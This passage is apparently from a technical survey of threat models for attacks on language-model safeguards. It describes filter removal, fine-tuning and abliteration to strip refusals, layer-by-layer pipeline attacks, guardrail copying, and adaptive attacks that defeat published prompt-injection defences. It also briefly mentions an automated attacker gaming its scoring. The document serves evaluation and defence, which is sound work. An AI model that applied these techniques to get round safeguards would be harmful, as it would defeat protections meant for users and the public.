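All of these defences protect the developer's property and make it harder to design inputs that fool the model. A fruit recogniser has no refusals to remove, so a weight extraction rate for it does not directly measure the strength of safety mechanisms. Stealing a model and getting forbidden answers from it can require very different capabilities. A thief who wants to sell a copy of the example assistant needs all of its weights but not its classifiers, while a user who wants a forbidden answer may only have to bypass the classifiers, without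 changing the weights.

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for language models on phones. Developers usually reduce the numerical precision of such models so that they fit on a phone, and this can weaken the models' refusals. Three of the seven models in the study gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter is a separate classifier with 15 million parameters that decides whether the model should receive a prompt. It cut unsafe answers by at least 87% on average and added about 135 milliseconds per prompt.

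The study's threat model starts with an adversary who publishes a corrupted model that misbehaves only at reduced precision. A casual user downloads it, notices that it hardly ever refuses, and gradually starts to seek harmful information. This user is now the attacker and owns the phone, so the filter works only if they leave it on. The researchers' test app could switch the filter off, which they needed for baseline measurements. The limitations section discusses training data and the power of the device, but not a user who removes the filter.

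A filter outside the model offers no protection against such a user because the model doesn't need it to compute an answer. A static-only attacker can remove the filter from the app's files, a dynamic-only attacker can override its verdict in memory, and either could load the model into another app. These attacks work however accurate the filter is. Accuracy still matters for users who aren't trying to get around the filter, and the 87% is a reasonable estimate of what they gain.

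Refusal training is harder to remove because it is part of the weights that produce the answer. Obfuscation has some safety value against an attacker who wants to train the refusals away, since it delays them in getting the model into a trainable form. A vendor might also use an enclave to make the model run only behind its filter, although the hardware defences above are meant to prevent theft and unauthorised use.

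When attackers can download the weights, there is no app to protect. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules can't apply to a file anyone may have, and that outside controls can't limit what people put into a model they run themselves. The only safety mechanisms left are those the developer built into the weights, such as refusal training.

### Changing the weights and changing the activations

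*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) divides tampering into changes to the weights and changes to the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes while it runs. An attacker can save changed weights to the model file, but changed activations last only for a single run.

This seems to partly match the distinction between static-only and dynamic-only attackers. The match is an interpretation, because Che and colleagues don't use those terms. Attacks on activations fit the dynamic-only class, but they require full knowledge of the model's internals, which most dynamic-only attackers of a hosted service lack.

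Attacks on weights mostly belong to the hybrid class. The usual method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on chosen examples. The attacker has to run the model on those examples to find out how to change the weights, and then saves the new weights. Without running the model, an attacker would have hardly any way to tell which of its billions of weights to change.

A static-only attacker can easily get a copy that somebody else has already tampered with. Che and colleagues tested one such public model, which had been fine-tuned to comply even with harmful requests. Once one hybrid attacker publishes a tampered model, other people need almost no capability to misuse it. A threat model for open weights should therefore cover the most capable person likely to share a tampered model, as well as the typical misuser.

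### Measuring fine-tuning in steps, data and cost

In each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired answers more likely. The number of steps multiplied by the batch size gives the number of examples processed, counting repeats. An attacker's data can range from only harmful answers to ordinary text with a few harmful examples mixed in.

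The cost of fine-tuning depends on the size of the model and how much of it the attacker trains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less computing power than training the whole model because it trains only a small set of added weights. The attacker's budget also has a natural upper limit, because someone who could afford a large fraction of the original training cost could train their own model without safeguards and would have little reason to attack an existing one.

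Very little fine-tuning can be enough to undo a defence. Che and colleagues tested eight methods of unlearning, which train a model to lose hazardous knowledge while keeping the rest. They tried to reverse the unlearning using at most 16 fine-tuning steps and 128 examples. A single step on a batch of 64 examples raised accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A claim that a defence withstands fine-tuning is therefore of little use unless it states how many steps and examples the defence can withstand.

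The number of training steps alone doesn't define an attacker's budget, because one large step can do more than many small ones, and some defences hold at one learning rate (the size of the adjustments) but fail at another. A useful description of the attacker gives the number of steps, the batch size, the data, whether they train all the weights, and how many settings they may try before picking the best.

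### TAR, an early attempt at tamper resistance

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), rehearses the attack during the developer's own training. At each stage, the training program simulates a fine-tuning attack of up to 64 steps, measures how unsafe the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, it looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

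λ₁ · average over attacks of *L*_unsafe(attack(*θ*)) + λ₂ · *L*_ability(*θ*).

The first term is small if the model stays safe after an attack. The second is small if the model keeps its general ability before any attack. The two λs set the balance between the terms. Without the second term, the developer could get perfect tamper resistance by replacing the weights with noise.

The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Random guessing scores 25%, and the undefended model scored 70.5% on biosecurity. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while a model with an earlier unlearning method averaged 64.9%. The TAR model's scores on chemical security and cybersecurity were even closer to 25%.

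TAR reduced general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average. It was also less resistant to some LoRA attacks and to unusual learning rates. TAR improved refusals modestly. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded in 63.9% of test cases against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

Later tests showed that the loss of ability was worse than it had seemed. Che and colleagues trained their own TAR models, which had a similar general knowledge score of 54%. But on a test of written conversation, the best of these models scored 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Multiple-choice questions had not revealed most of the damage because a model can pick the right letter without being able to write a coherent paragraph.

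The table shows how the original model and the best version from four of the eight unlearning methods did in Che and colleagues' tests. The middle columns give accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Method | No attack | Best of five input attacks | Best of six tampering attacks | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
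| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A red team that could only send inputs would have thought representation rerouting was excellent. The best input attack gained 2 points against it, while the best tampering attack gained 40. TAR held up well against both kinds of attack, but few people would want to use the resulting model.

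### TamperBench

Developers of tampering defences have tended to choose the attackers they test against, and this affects their results. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of open-weight risk management in which Casper and colleagues observe that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas other teams' tests support resistance to only several hundred.

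TamperBench applies the same attacks and measurements to every model. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. Eight of the attacks change the weights and one changes internal representations at run time. For each attack on each model, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. The search simulates an attacker who has time to experiment, which most earlier tests did not do.

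The main measure is StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how far an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. It is an average quality score, not an attack success rate. The search accepted only models that had lost at most 10% of their score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, an attack can appear to succeed by producing a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost much of its knowledge. Full fine-tuning without the limit cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

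At least one attack scored above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, was the most damaging attack on 14 of them. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 and ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so an attacker gained little from the more elaborate method. The run-time attack was comparatively mild on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This suggests that changing the weights gives an attacker a real advantage over changing activations alone, but the evidence comes from a single run-time attack, and a dynamic-only attacker could try many others.

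Size offered no protection in the few larger models tested. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

The defences mostly failed. The public TAR model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack it answered about 18% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three base models, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

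Some of the defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the team also tried an attack limited to 64 steps with only 2% harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut this attack's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength LoRA attack still scored at least 0.82 against every version of the two defences in this comparison. Booster might therefore help against accidental damage, or where a provider limits how customers may fine-tune, but it is close to useless against someone who has the weights and chooses the data.

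### Attackers who skip fine-tuning

A defence against fine-tuning can also fail against attacks that don't use fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, against two simple attacks that involve no training. Prefilling writes the start of the model's answer and leaves the file unchanged, so it fits the dynamic-only class. Abliteration finds an activation pattern associated with refusal and removes it from the weights. It is a hybrid attack because the attacker runs the model and then edits the file.

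The table shows the share of requests for which each attack worked against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using one of three sets of harmful requests. For abliteration, a request counts as a success if any of up to 96 variants succeeded.

| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
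| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

The hybrid attack did far better than the dynamic-only one, partly because it had 96 tries and prefilling had only one. When limited to a single variant, abliteration worked on 4% of requests against SEAM if the variant was chosen at random, and on 58% if the attackers had picked it by testing on other requests. Testing variants in private is therefore valuable, and nobody can detect or stop it when the attacker holds the weights.

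Adding prefilling to abliteration sometimes made the attack less successful. On another set of requests, it lowered the success rate against SEAM from 96% to 88%. A hybrid attacker can leave out the prefilling in such cases. But on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, the combination worked on 80% of requests against SEAM, compared with 20% for prefilling alone and 41% for abliteration alone.

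Both defences were designed against an attacker who fine-tunes. Fine-tuning is only one of many techniques permitted by the attacker's actual capability, which is possession of the weights. Kuo and colleagues propose training against abliteration as well, which reduced the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%. They attribute the underlying weakness to harmful knowledge that remains in the model after a safeguard has suppressed it. Hossain and colleagues mention, but don't test, the alternative of building models that never acquire this knowledge.

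### Whether tampering predicts other attacks

A developer that never releases weights can still tamper with its own model as a stress test. Anyone who holds the weights can also send the model inputs, so a model that withstood every possible attack by a weight holder would also withstand every jailbreak. But real tests use only a few attacks, so experiments are needed to show whether tampering results predict resistance to jailbreaks.

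Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning attacks with input attacks on 65 models, consisting of eight saved versions from each of the eight unlearning methods and one public TAR model. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best of five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private attack that most of the authors couldn't see, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

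Harmful fine-tuning broke nearly everything, so it overestimated the danger from input attacks and didn't show which models were weak against them. Milder tampering was more informative. Pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text both correlated with the success of input attacks, though more weakly for the private one. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that already used input attacks raised its correlation with the worst input attack from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest improvement.

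All 65 models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and versions saved from the same training run resemble each other, so the study contains far fewer than 65 independent cases. In a parallel experiment on refusals, with only nine models, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but the researchers found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation.

For a hosted service, a tampering test gives a cautious estimate of how the model would behave if a jailbreak reached it. It can't show whether the classifiers on the company's servers would stop the request first, because the test bypasses them.

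## What the attacker knows and sees of a hosted system

A user of the example assistant's hosted service can send messages, read the replies and time each reply, but has no access to the weights or classifiers. In software protection terms, this user is a dynamic-only attacker, since they can only run the system. They are a fairly weak one because they see only what the company's servers send back, whereas the owner of a phone can pause the app and read its memory.

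### How an outsider gets something to study

Outsiders can still obtain files to examine, most easily when the developer publishes them. The company in the example also offers its assistant as a phone app and as downloadable weights. If all three versions share the same weights and classifiers, a hosted user can analyze the files and use what they learn against the service. This user is a hybrid attacker despite never having had access to a server.

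Developers also publish descriptions of their defences. Anthropic released a detailed list of the harms that the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 should and should not block. Customers need this information to know what they can use the model for, but attackers can read it too.

Other parts leak through the replies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two examples. With a small set of fixed queries, researchers recovered more than 60% of the system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Other researchers used queries alone to work out the internal width of commercial language models and the weights of one layer, up to some symmetries, which is far less than the whole model.

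Attackers can also use a stand-in for the hosted system. Some attack inputs found on open-weight models, whose internals are fully visible, also work on closed ones. Or an attacker can train a local model to imitate the hosted system's replies. A company can forbid this in its terms of use, but it can't stop people from computing on their own machines. A realistic dynamic-only class for a hosted system therefore includes stand-ins, and a red team allowed only to type into the chat window tests a smaller class of attacker than the real one.

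### Knowledge and capabilities in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they know and, separately, by what they control. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, training data and model weights. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and uses the same interface as everyone else. A grey-box attacker is in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights, or have the weights but not the training data.

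Grey-box is a wide category. If a company runs a public open-weight model behind private filters, an attacker knows everything about the model and nothing about the filters. If another company keeps its model private but publishes its filter, the situation is reversed. Both attackers are grey-box, but they would start with different layers. A threat model is more useful if it describes the attacker's knowledge of each layer instead of giving one label for the whole system.

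For generative AI, which produces text or images, the taxonomy lists four capabilities. The last column applies them to the example assistant.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify some of the training data | Someone who posts text where the company collects its data |
| Query access | Send chosen inputs and receive the outputs | Any user of the hosted service |
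| Resource control | Modify documents or web pages that the model will read | A stranger who plants text on a page |
| Model control | Modify the weights, through a public fine-tuning service or open weights | Anyone who downloads the weights |

For predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts, the list has six entries. Training data control, model control and query access appear again. The other three are control of the deployed model's inputs, control of the source code, and "label limit", a restriction under which the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels. The longer list matters for chatbots too, because the assistant's input and output classifiers count as predictive models under this division. Every user who words a message to get past the input classifier is controlling that classifier's input.

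Separating knowledge from control helps describe cases such as leaked weights. An attacker with a stolen copy of the weights has white-box knowledge of the hosted model but no control over it. They can't remove its refusals, but they can use the copy to develop inputs that get around them.

### What comes back after each try

Query access can mean very different things. Some services let users adjust how random the answers are, and some return probabilities along with the text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which describes successful attacks on 12 published defences, distinguish three settings. They differ mainly in the feedback that the attacker gets. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.)

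| Setting | What the attacker can see | What a failed try teaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals (white-box) | The architecture, the weights and every intermediate value | Which small changes to the input would bring success closer |
| Output scores (black-box) | The text, usually, and a score for each possible token | Whether this try came closer than the last one |
| Text only (black-box) | The final text or verdict | Only that it failed, and how the refusal was worded |

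Suppose an assistant has a 0.1% chance of starting a forbidden answer, and a new wording of the request raises the chance to 0.4%. An attacker who sees output scores notices the improvement after one query. An attacker who sees only text would get refusals almost every time with either wording, and would need hundreds of queries to find out that the change had helped.

Richer feedback doesn't always help an attacker. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, because text changes in whole tokens and a small change in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They generally recommend methods that work directly on the text, which don't need access to the model's internals. A white-box red team that relies on gradients could therefore do worse than a good text-only one, although the best possible white-box attack is at least as good as any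 text-only attack.

In all three settings, Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power and knows how the defence works. They wanted to find out whether each defence is effective at all, not how hard it is to break. They cite a nineteenth-century rule about military ciphers to support the assumption about knowledge.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how computer security researchers extended the idea well beyond ciphers, so that "security by obscurity" is now a term of criticism.

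Hall and colleagues concede that if a developer installs the best protections available and doesn't disclose how they work, attackers may need longer to find a weakness. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, which is risky and can create a false sense of security. Secrecy also keeps well-meaning outsiders from finding flaws and other developers from learning about them.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, formalize this last argument. In their model, good hackers report the flaws they find and bad hackers exploit or sell them. Both groups are equally skilled, but bad hackers tend to gain more from finding a flaw. Only closed systems take effort to examine, so they mostly attract hackers who expect a large reward, and those are disproportionately the bad ones. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, the first person to find a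 flaw is more likely to report it if the system is open than if it is closed.

The proof requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free, and it concerns openness to the public. The model doesn't cover a developer who briefs a red team in private. Private briefing makes the system easier to examine only for good hackers, which should be better still, but it reaches very few of them.

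The principle is also harder to apply to AI classifiers than to ciphers. A cipher's users can replace its secret key after a leak, but a classifier has no obvious counterpart to a key. Its weights determine which messages pass, so someone who steals them can search offline for a message that passes, and retraining the classifier takes far longer than picking a new key. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a filter that works only while its weights stay secret is weak, though it may still be worth having.

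### How much to tell the red team

Developers have given government red-teamers far more than a user gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received details of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, the detailed content policy and direct access to the classifiers' scores. They also received versions of the model that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against one defence after another. According to Anthropic, this helped the testers concentrate on valuable areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". In the terms of Nasr and colleagues, the testers had access to output scores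 rather than text only, at least for the classifiers.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a similar arrangement. UK AISI could read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, which is the reasoning these models write out before giving a verdict. OpenAI also switched off selected mitigations so testers could probe one part at a time. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. UK AISI confirmed that its evaluations of both companies' systems benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

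The objection is that such a team doesn't resemble any real attacker. OpenAI points out that real attackers would have neither the testers' information nor their tools, and that it had disabled account bans for the testers. Some of the failures the testers found would be much harder for a malicious user to find. By the end of the project, attacks that worked on the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many moderation flags. An ordinary user who set off that many would probably have been banned.

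An earlier Anthropic bug bounty, which rewarded outsiders for finding flaws, put participants closer to a real attacker's position. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and let them use any jailbreak technique against a prototype of its classifiers. The 183 active participants could bring more varied approaches than a small expert team, but they had less to work with. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI says that robustness varies a lot with access, subject and provider, which makes the field hard to follow.

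The usual reply to the objection is that secrets don't last, because employees leave, documents leak, and attackers can infer a good deal from a system's behaviour. This is a fair point about a defence's design, which changes slowly. It is a much less convincing reason to disable account bans during testing, because knowing how a system works doesn't restore a suspended account.

A developer has good reason to run both kinds of test. An informed attacker can do everything an uninformed one can, so by the earlier inequality the best informed attack succeeds at least as often. If a well-briefed team tries hard and fails, outsiders probably have little chance. If the team succeeds, the developer has found a flaw to fix, but only a test with an outsider's knowledge can help estimate how likely an outsider is to find it.

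### STACK: finding out which layer said no

The best evidence on what attackers can infer comes from *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study of layered safeguards. Its pipeline was much like the example assistant's. An input classifier gives each message a score from 0 to 1, the model writes an answer, and an output classifier scores the answer. If either score reaches its threshold, the user gets nothing. The model was the open-weight Qwen3-14B. The best filters were two copies of Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, given instructions and a few worked examples. They beat four purpose-built safety filters. The team set the thresholds so that the pipeline rejected 15% of harmless requests, which is stricter than would be practical for most real services.

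McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the layers:

- separable: the attacker can run each layer by itself;
- semi-separable: the attacker has to send everything through the whole pipeline, but can tell which layer blocked it;
- inseparable: the attacker learns only whether the pipeline as a whole gave an answer.

A semi-separable attacker might read the layer's name in an error message, or infer it from a refusal's wording or latency.

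Knowing which layer blocked an attempt can greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. Suppose there are three independent layers, and a random trick has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past any one of them. An attacker who sees only the overall result must find three working tricks at once, which takes a million tries on average. An attacker who also sees which layer blocked each attempt can solve the layers one after another, in about 300 tries. Real layers are not independent and the tricks can interfere with each other, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

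The main tests used a set of unambiguously harmful requests about weapons. The success rate is the share of requests for which at least one try got a harmful answer that a judge rated as fully specific and convincing. An ordinary jailbreak method, which rephrases requests persuasively, reached 99% against the bare model with 40 tries per request, and 0% against the pipeline. Two other ordinary methods also scored 0% against the pipeline. The researchers' own attack, which deals with the layers in stages, reached 71% with semi-separable access. Another version, developed on a stand-in pipeline with different filters, reached 33% on the real target.

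Feedback explains only part of the jump from 0% to 71%. Some of the difference comes from adapting to the defence at all, since the ordinary attacks took no account of the filters. The 71% is also the best result from four versions of the attack. The gap between 71% and 33% is hard to interpret too, because the stronger attack used 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor (about $1,000) and the other used only 15 (about $30). Neither sum includes the cost of earlier experiments.

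The 33% also needs a correction in the other direction. McKenzie and colleagues say this attack needs no feedback from the target's layers, but to save time they chose which versions to use by testing them against individual layers, which a truly inseparable attacker couldn't do. They argue that testing on the whole pipeline would also work, only more slowly. The attack would also fail against a filter that reads the answer while the model is still writing it, as some commercial filters do. However, it sent the target only 40 queries per request, so the provider would have less chance of noticing.

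The layers still helped, since 71% is well below the bare model's 99%. But a red team using only ordinary methods would have reported a perfect defence.

Commercial systems also revealed which component had blocked a query. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed this in its responses, and attackers could infer it for OpenAI's GPT-5. By working layer by layer, the team got harmful answers from both systems. Both companies confirmed the problem and fixed some of the weaknesses. The researchers had Anthropic's permission, and believe that Anthropic would otherwise have banned their account for the number of harmful queries they sent. This supports OpenAI's point about moderation flags, at least for attackers who can't easily open another account.

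McKenzie and colleagues recommend several remedies:

- make all refusals look alike, for example by having the model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request;
- run every request through all the layers, even if an early one has flagged it, so that the response time gives nothing away;
- keep the filters and their close relatives out of open-weight releases and public moderation services;
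- train the filters on private data, or build them from a model that isn't public, so that stand-ins resemble them less.

The first two have drawbacks. Running the model on requests that the input classifier has already rejected uses extra computing power, and an innocent user whose request is blocked by mistake doesn't find out why. Developers sometimes choose to be more helpful. For example, when a biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 fires, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets some kind of answer, but can see the switch and so learns that a classifier caused it.

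All four remedies work by keeping information from attackers, so they are a form of security by obscurity. Hall and colleagues would accept them as one measure among several. A developer who adopts them should still test the pipeline against someone who knows which layer is blocking, because response times and small differences in wording are hard to hide completely.

### Copying a commercial guardrail

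STACK used a stand-in built from public models. An attacker could instead try to copy the target's own filter. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*. They sent prompts to each service and used its responses to train a small open-weight model to react the same way, with extra training on prompts where the two disagreed. The queries cost less than $85.

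Yao and colleagues report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for their copies, but they measured it with multiple-choice questions about ethical values, not with decisions to block or allow a request. When the copies had to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, they were right 84% to 90% of the time. These figures compare the copies' answers with the correct labels, so they don't show how often a copy agrees with its original.

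The copies were rough imitations, and better for some kinds of attack than others. On a scale where lower is safer, one automatic judge rated ChatGPT's responses to jailbreak prompts at 0.025 and the copy's at 0.201. For prompt injections the two were much closer, at 0.164 and 0.219. The copies also imitate the whole service, because an outsider sees only the final response and can't separate the effect of the filter from that of refusal training.

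The study doesn't test whether attacks developed on a copy also work on the original, which is what an attacker would most want to know. The 33% in STACK is better evidence on that question, even though its stand-in wasn't designed to copy the target. Yao and colleagues suggest countering extraction by watching for query patterns that look like probing, giving less informative responses to suspicious requests, and changing the filter's policy over time so that a copy goes out of date.

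### An error message in the example assistant

Suppose the example company's hosted service now has its own weights and classifiers, so the phone app and the download no longer help an attacker. The service answers every blocked request with "I can't help with that" after the same delay. An outside attacker is then dynamic-only and black-box, sees only text, and has inseparable access to the layers.

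Customers complain that they can't tell why the assistant turns down reasonable questions, so the company replaces its single refusal sentence with three error messages, one each for the input classifier, the model's own refusal and the output classifier. The attacker still can't open any files and sees only text, so they remain dynamic-only. But their access is now semi-separable, and they are now a grey-box attacker because they know there are three layers and can map what each one blocks.

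The weights, the classifiers, and the attacker's skill and budget have not changed. But if the company's red team ran its tests when all refusals looked alike, it measured the success rate of a weaker class of attacker than the service now faces, and it needs to test again with the new messages switched on.

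## Fixed attack lists and attackers who adapt

An attacker can adapt to a refusal by rewording the request, reading the reply and rewording it again. The easiest way for the company to test its example assistant is to send several hundred known jailbreaks and count how many work, but this doesn't measure how well the assistant resists an attacker who adapts. Some published defences stopped almost every attack on a fixed list, while adaptive attackers got past them more than 90% of the time.

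### The distinction in older fields

Network security has a very similar distinction. *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model* (Ponikwar and Hof, 2016) describes attackers on the radio networks that cars use to exchange warnings. A dynamic attacker changes their behaviour in response to the network or the target, and a static attacker doesn't. Simple malware built only to send spam is static, while a long-running intrusion campaign that responds to new security measures is dynamic. The paper treats adaptability as separate from the attacker's other properties. One of its dynamic attackers is just a driver stuck in traffic who broadcasts false hazard warnings to clear a lane.

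Cryptographers rank attackers by how much control they have over the texts they learn from. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker has some messages and their encrypted versions but didn't choose the messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker chooses them. In the weaker version of this attack, they must submit all their choices at once, while in the adaptive version they can base each choice on earlier encryptions. A similar ranking covers attackers who can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted.

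The top of this ladder carries over well to AI testing. Sending a batch of prompts without looking at the replies corresponds to the one-off choice, and holding a conversation in which the attacker responds to refusals corresponds to the adaptive one. The bottom has no close match, because someone who only watches other people's chats isn't attacking a safety mechanism.

Adaptive attackers can succeed with very little feedback. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a common way of encrypting messages with RSA. The server revealed only whether each submitted ciphertext decrypted to a correctly formatted message, but about a million of these responses were enough to recover a secret message. The example assistant's three error messages leak information in much the same way.

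In multi-party protocols, several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs, and an attacker takes over some of them. Under static corruption, the attacker chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts. Under adaptive corruption, the attacker can choose during the run. Suppose 100 parties publicly draw five members at random to hold the pieces of a secret, and the attacker can corrupt ten parties. A static attacker controls all five in about one run out of 300,000, while an adaptive attacker can wait for the draw and then corrupt those five.

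The distinction between static and adaptive corruption is a poor match for fixed attack lists, because a static corrupter fixes only the set of victims and can still adapt every message those victims send. The closest AI equivalent to choosing victims is choosing which web page or supplier to compromise.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) uses "static" in another sense, for an attack text that must work unchanged on every question, even though an attacker model develops the text through repeated trials. Anthropic similarly asks human testers for "universal" jailbreaks that work across eight forbidden questions. These attackers adapt while developing the attack, then reuse it unchanged. A red team therefore needs to record both how it developed an attack and whether the text changed between targets.

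### Earlier lessons from image classifiers

Researchers first learned the value of adaptive testing from image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences and found that seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker. They broke six completely and one partly. Two years later Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, whose developers had tried to test them adaptively but had used tests that were too weak.

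Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers largely forgot this lesson. Many test a defence on jailbreaks that worked against older models, or run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. Zhan and colleagues were one exception. In 2025 they adapted attacks to eight published prompt injection defences and got past all of them, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

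### The adaptive loop and its four forms

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate attacks, scores how well each one did, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next candidates. The loop has four common forms:

- Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text should help. One well-known method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of 20 tokens.
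- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, rewarding it for attempts that score well. In the study, the attacker model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per sample, and it could read the methods section of the paper on the defence. OpenAI's GPT-Red is a more elaborate attacker of this kind.
- Search keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model write variations on the better ones. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10.
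- Human red-teamers do all four steps themselves. Over 500 people took part in the study's online competition, which had $20,000 in prizes, and they could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it ran.

Newer work supports Nasr and colleagues' doubts about gradient methods. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted a gradient method to AI agents, and later researchers cite the paper as evidence that such methods are less effective on larger and newer models.

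Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the scoring. In one case, the reinforcement learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which proved nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Twelve defences, tested again

The 12 defences fall into four types. Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the model's input. Training defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks. Filters are separate classifiers. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

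The table covers the seven defences that Nasr and colleagues added to ordinary models in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template. The adaptive attack is the search method, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Each figure is the attack's success rate across about 80 scenarios.

| Defence | Type | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
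|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

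The other five defences did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% on the fixed attacks to 96% under search. StruQ, another training defence, failed in every case tested. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training defence against jailbreaks, and 98% of the time against RPO, a prompting defence. Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret key, originally had a miss rate near zero, but the attackers bypassed it every time.

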